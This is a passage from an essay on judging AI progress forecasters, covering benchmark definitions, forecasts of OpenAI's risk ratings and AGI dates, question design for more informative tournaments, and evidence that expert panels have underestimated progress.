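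The definition of success can change a result even more. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cites METR's finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. When maintainers judged the work, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 minutes. If time horizons double every four months, growing from 8 minutes to 50 takes nearly a year.

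Whether a threshold has been reached can depend on the amount of data. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the parity announced on ForecastBench means only that AI systems and skilled people are statistically indistinguishable. A tournament with fewer questions would reach parity in this sense sooner.

### From benchmarks to dangerous capabilities and general AI

Most people want benchmark forecasts because they want to know when AI systems will be able to do something dangerous, or do most of what people do. A good record of predicting benchmark scores supports a forecast of those abilities only if the forecaster also understands how the scores relate to them.

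The 2025 survey came closest to testing this directly, with four questions about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three rose. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. Three related questions aren't enough to show that the respondents lacked skill, but the results give no evidence that accuracy on benchmarks carries over to risk levels.

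The fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category from its framework. All four questions depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as on what its models could do, and some respondents expected the company to avoid reporting higher risks. But Epoch AI thinks the forecast on biological risks was low mainly because respondents underestimated how much a language model could help someone with little training.

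Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who correctly predicts the length of checkable tasks that AI can complete could still be badly wrong about when AI will be able to run a research programme.

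Experts disagree about what benchmark scores imply even when they agree about the scores. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, examined where they disagree about what measured research ability implies for the speed of progress. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, who expected general AI around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. They differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about general ability. If they predict the same scores, benchmark results cannot show which of them is right about general AI.

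The survey results fit this account. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected them later averaged +0.059, where higher is better (p = 0.39). The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risks by 2100. This wasn't a strong test, since only a small part of the record concerned AI and every participant faced the same outcomes. But it gives no support for ranking long-term forecasts by short-term scores.

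Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the hardest threshold to measure. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would later date the creation of AGI to about that time. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 replied that saturating their benchmark doesn't prove AGI. The institute's panel defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when most panelists agree that such a system exists.

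When the panel votes on the outcome, it is clear who decides, but forecasters must then partly predict other people's opinions. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers thank the institute for revising its launch report after they found an error in how it presented a question of this kind. The AGI results are also easy to misquote because the median date is conditional. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. This implies about a 40% chance by 2050. The unconditional median is closer to 2057, since the experts give a 75% chance of agreement by 2065 if it happens before 2100.

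Another question, from the 2022 tournament, asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this 9% and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will favor the experts 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, so the more probable outcome will provide almost no evidence about which group forecasts better.

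### Questions that would provide more evidence

Organisers can learn more about forecasters from the same events by asking for a probability distribution over the score instead of a yes/no answer. If the score is normally distributed, asking only whether it passes its expected value keeps 64% of the information about whether a forecast was too high or too low. A threshold two standard deviations above the expected value keeps 13%, so organisers would need nearly eight times as many questions to learn as much as they would from full distributions. They can still calculate the probability of passing any threshold from a full distribution.

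A consensus distribution has to include both disagreement among experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that each accounted for about half of the total variation in expert forecasts. With that split, the combined distribution has a standard deviation about 41% larger than a typical expert's. A challenger compared only with the median expert could seem unusually good at anticipating fast progress that many experts also predicted.

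Short-dated questions help because they separate one period's surprise from the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Asking for a score quarterly would give up to four times as many independent periods as asking annually, though the gain will be smaller if the same unexpected trend lasts for several quarters.

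The largest gain comes from having the challenger forecast above the consensus on some questions and below it on others. If she is above it on ten benchmarks and equally far below it on another ten, any surprise that moves all the benchmarks together cancels out. With a correlation of 0.6 between benchmarks, the 20 questions then count as 50 independent ones, compared with 1.6 if she were on the same side of the consensus every time. Organisers can encourage this by asking which of two benchmarks will improve more. Questions outside AI, such as the price of hydrogen, also help distinguish a forecaster who understands AI from one who is optimistic about all technology.

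The resolution rules should specify the version of the test, the harness, who runs the test and which models count. They also need a fallback in case the organisers replace the test or stop reporting the score. When the 2025 survey closed, for example, the best available RE-Bench result covered only five of its seven tasks, and nobody had tested some of the newest models. Evaluators should score every question on the planned date, even if no system has crossed the threshold.

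### What a consistent error is worth

Consistent errors on AI questions can be informative even though the questions are strongly correlated. A single surprise may explain why every benchmark result in one year exceeds the consensus forecast, but if this keeps happening in separate years, the more natural explanation is that the forecasters underestimate progress.

There is some evidence of such a pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which scores on MATH and other benchmarks were far higher than experts and superforecasters had thought likely. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel were also too low. These are at most three separate periods, and the first two overlap. If a biased panel were too low in 80% of periods and an unbiased one in 50%, three underestimates in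 a row would favour bias by (0.8/0.5)³, or about 4 to 1. The size of the misses strengthens the case for bias, since the superforecasters in 2022 gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of less than 10%.

The panel's revisions point the same way. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, its experts raised their forecast of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, and its superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. One upward revision is a reasonable response to news, but a long series of them would suggest bias, because forecasters who use all the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, lengthened its timelines during 2025, then shortened them slightly in August 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

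But some forecasts of faster progress were also wrong. AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its measures for 2025, and the survey respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. *2025 in AI predictions* lists bolder forecasts that failed, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The evidence of bias is that particular panels predicted too little progress by particular amounts, which doesn't mean that everyone who predicted more was right.

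If an expert panel consistently underestimates AI progress, a challenger who always predicts somewhat faster progress has a real advantage while the bias lasts. The advantage is in calibration, and anyone could match it by raising the panel's forecasts by the amount of its past errors. A challenger who claims a better understanding of AI should have to beat the panel's forecasts after this correction.
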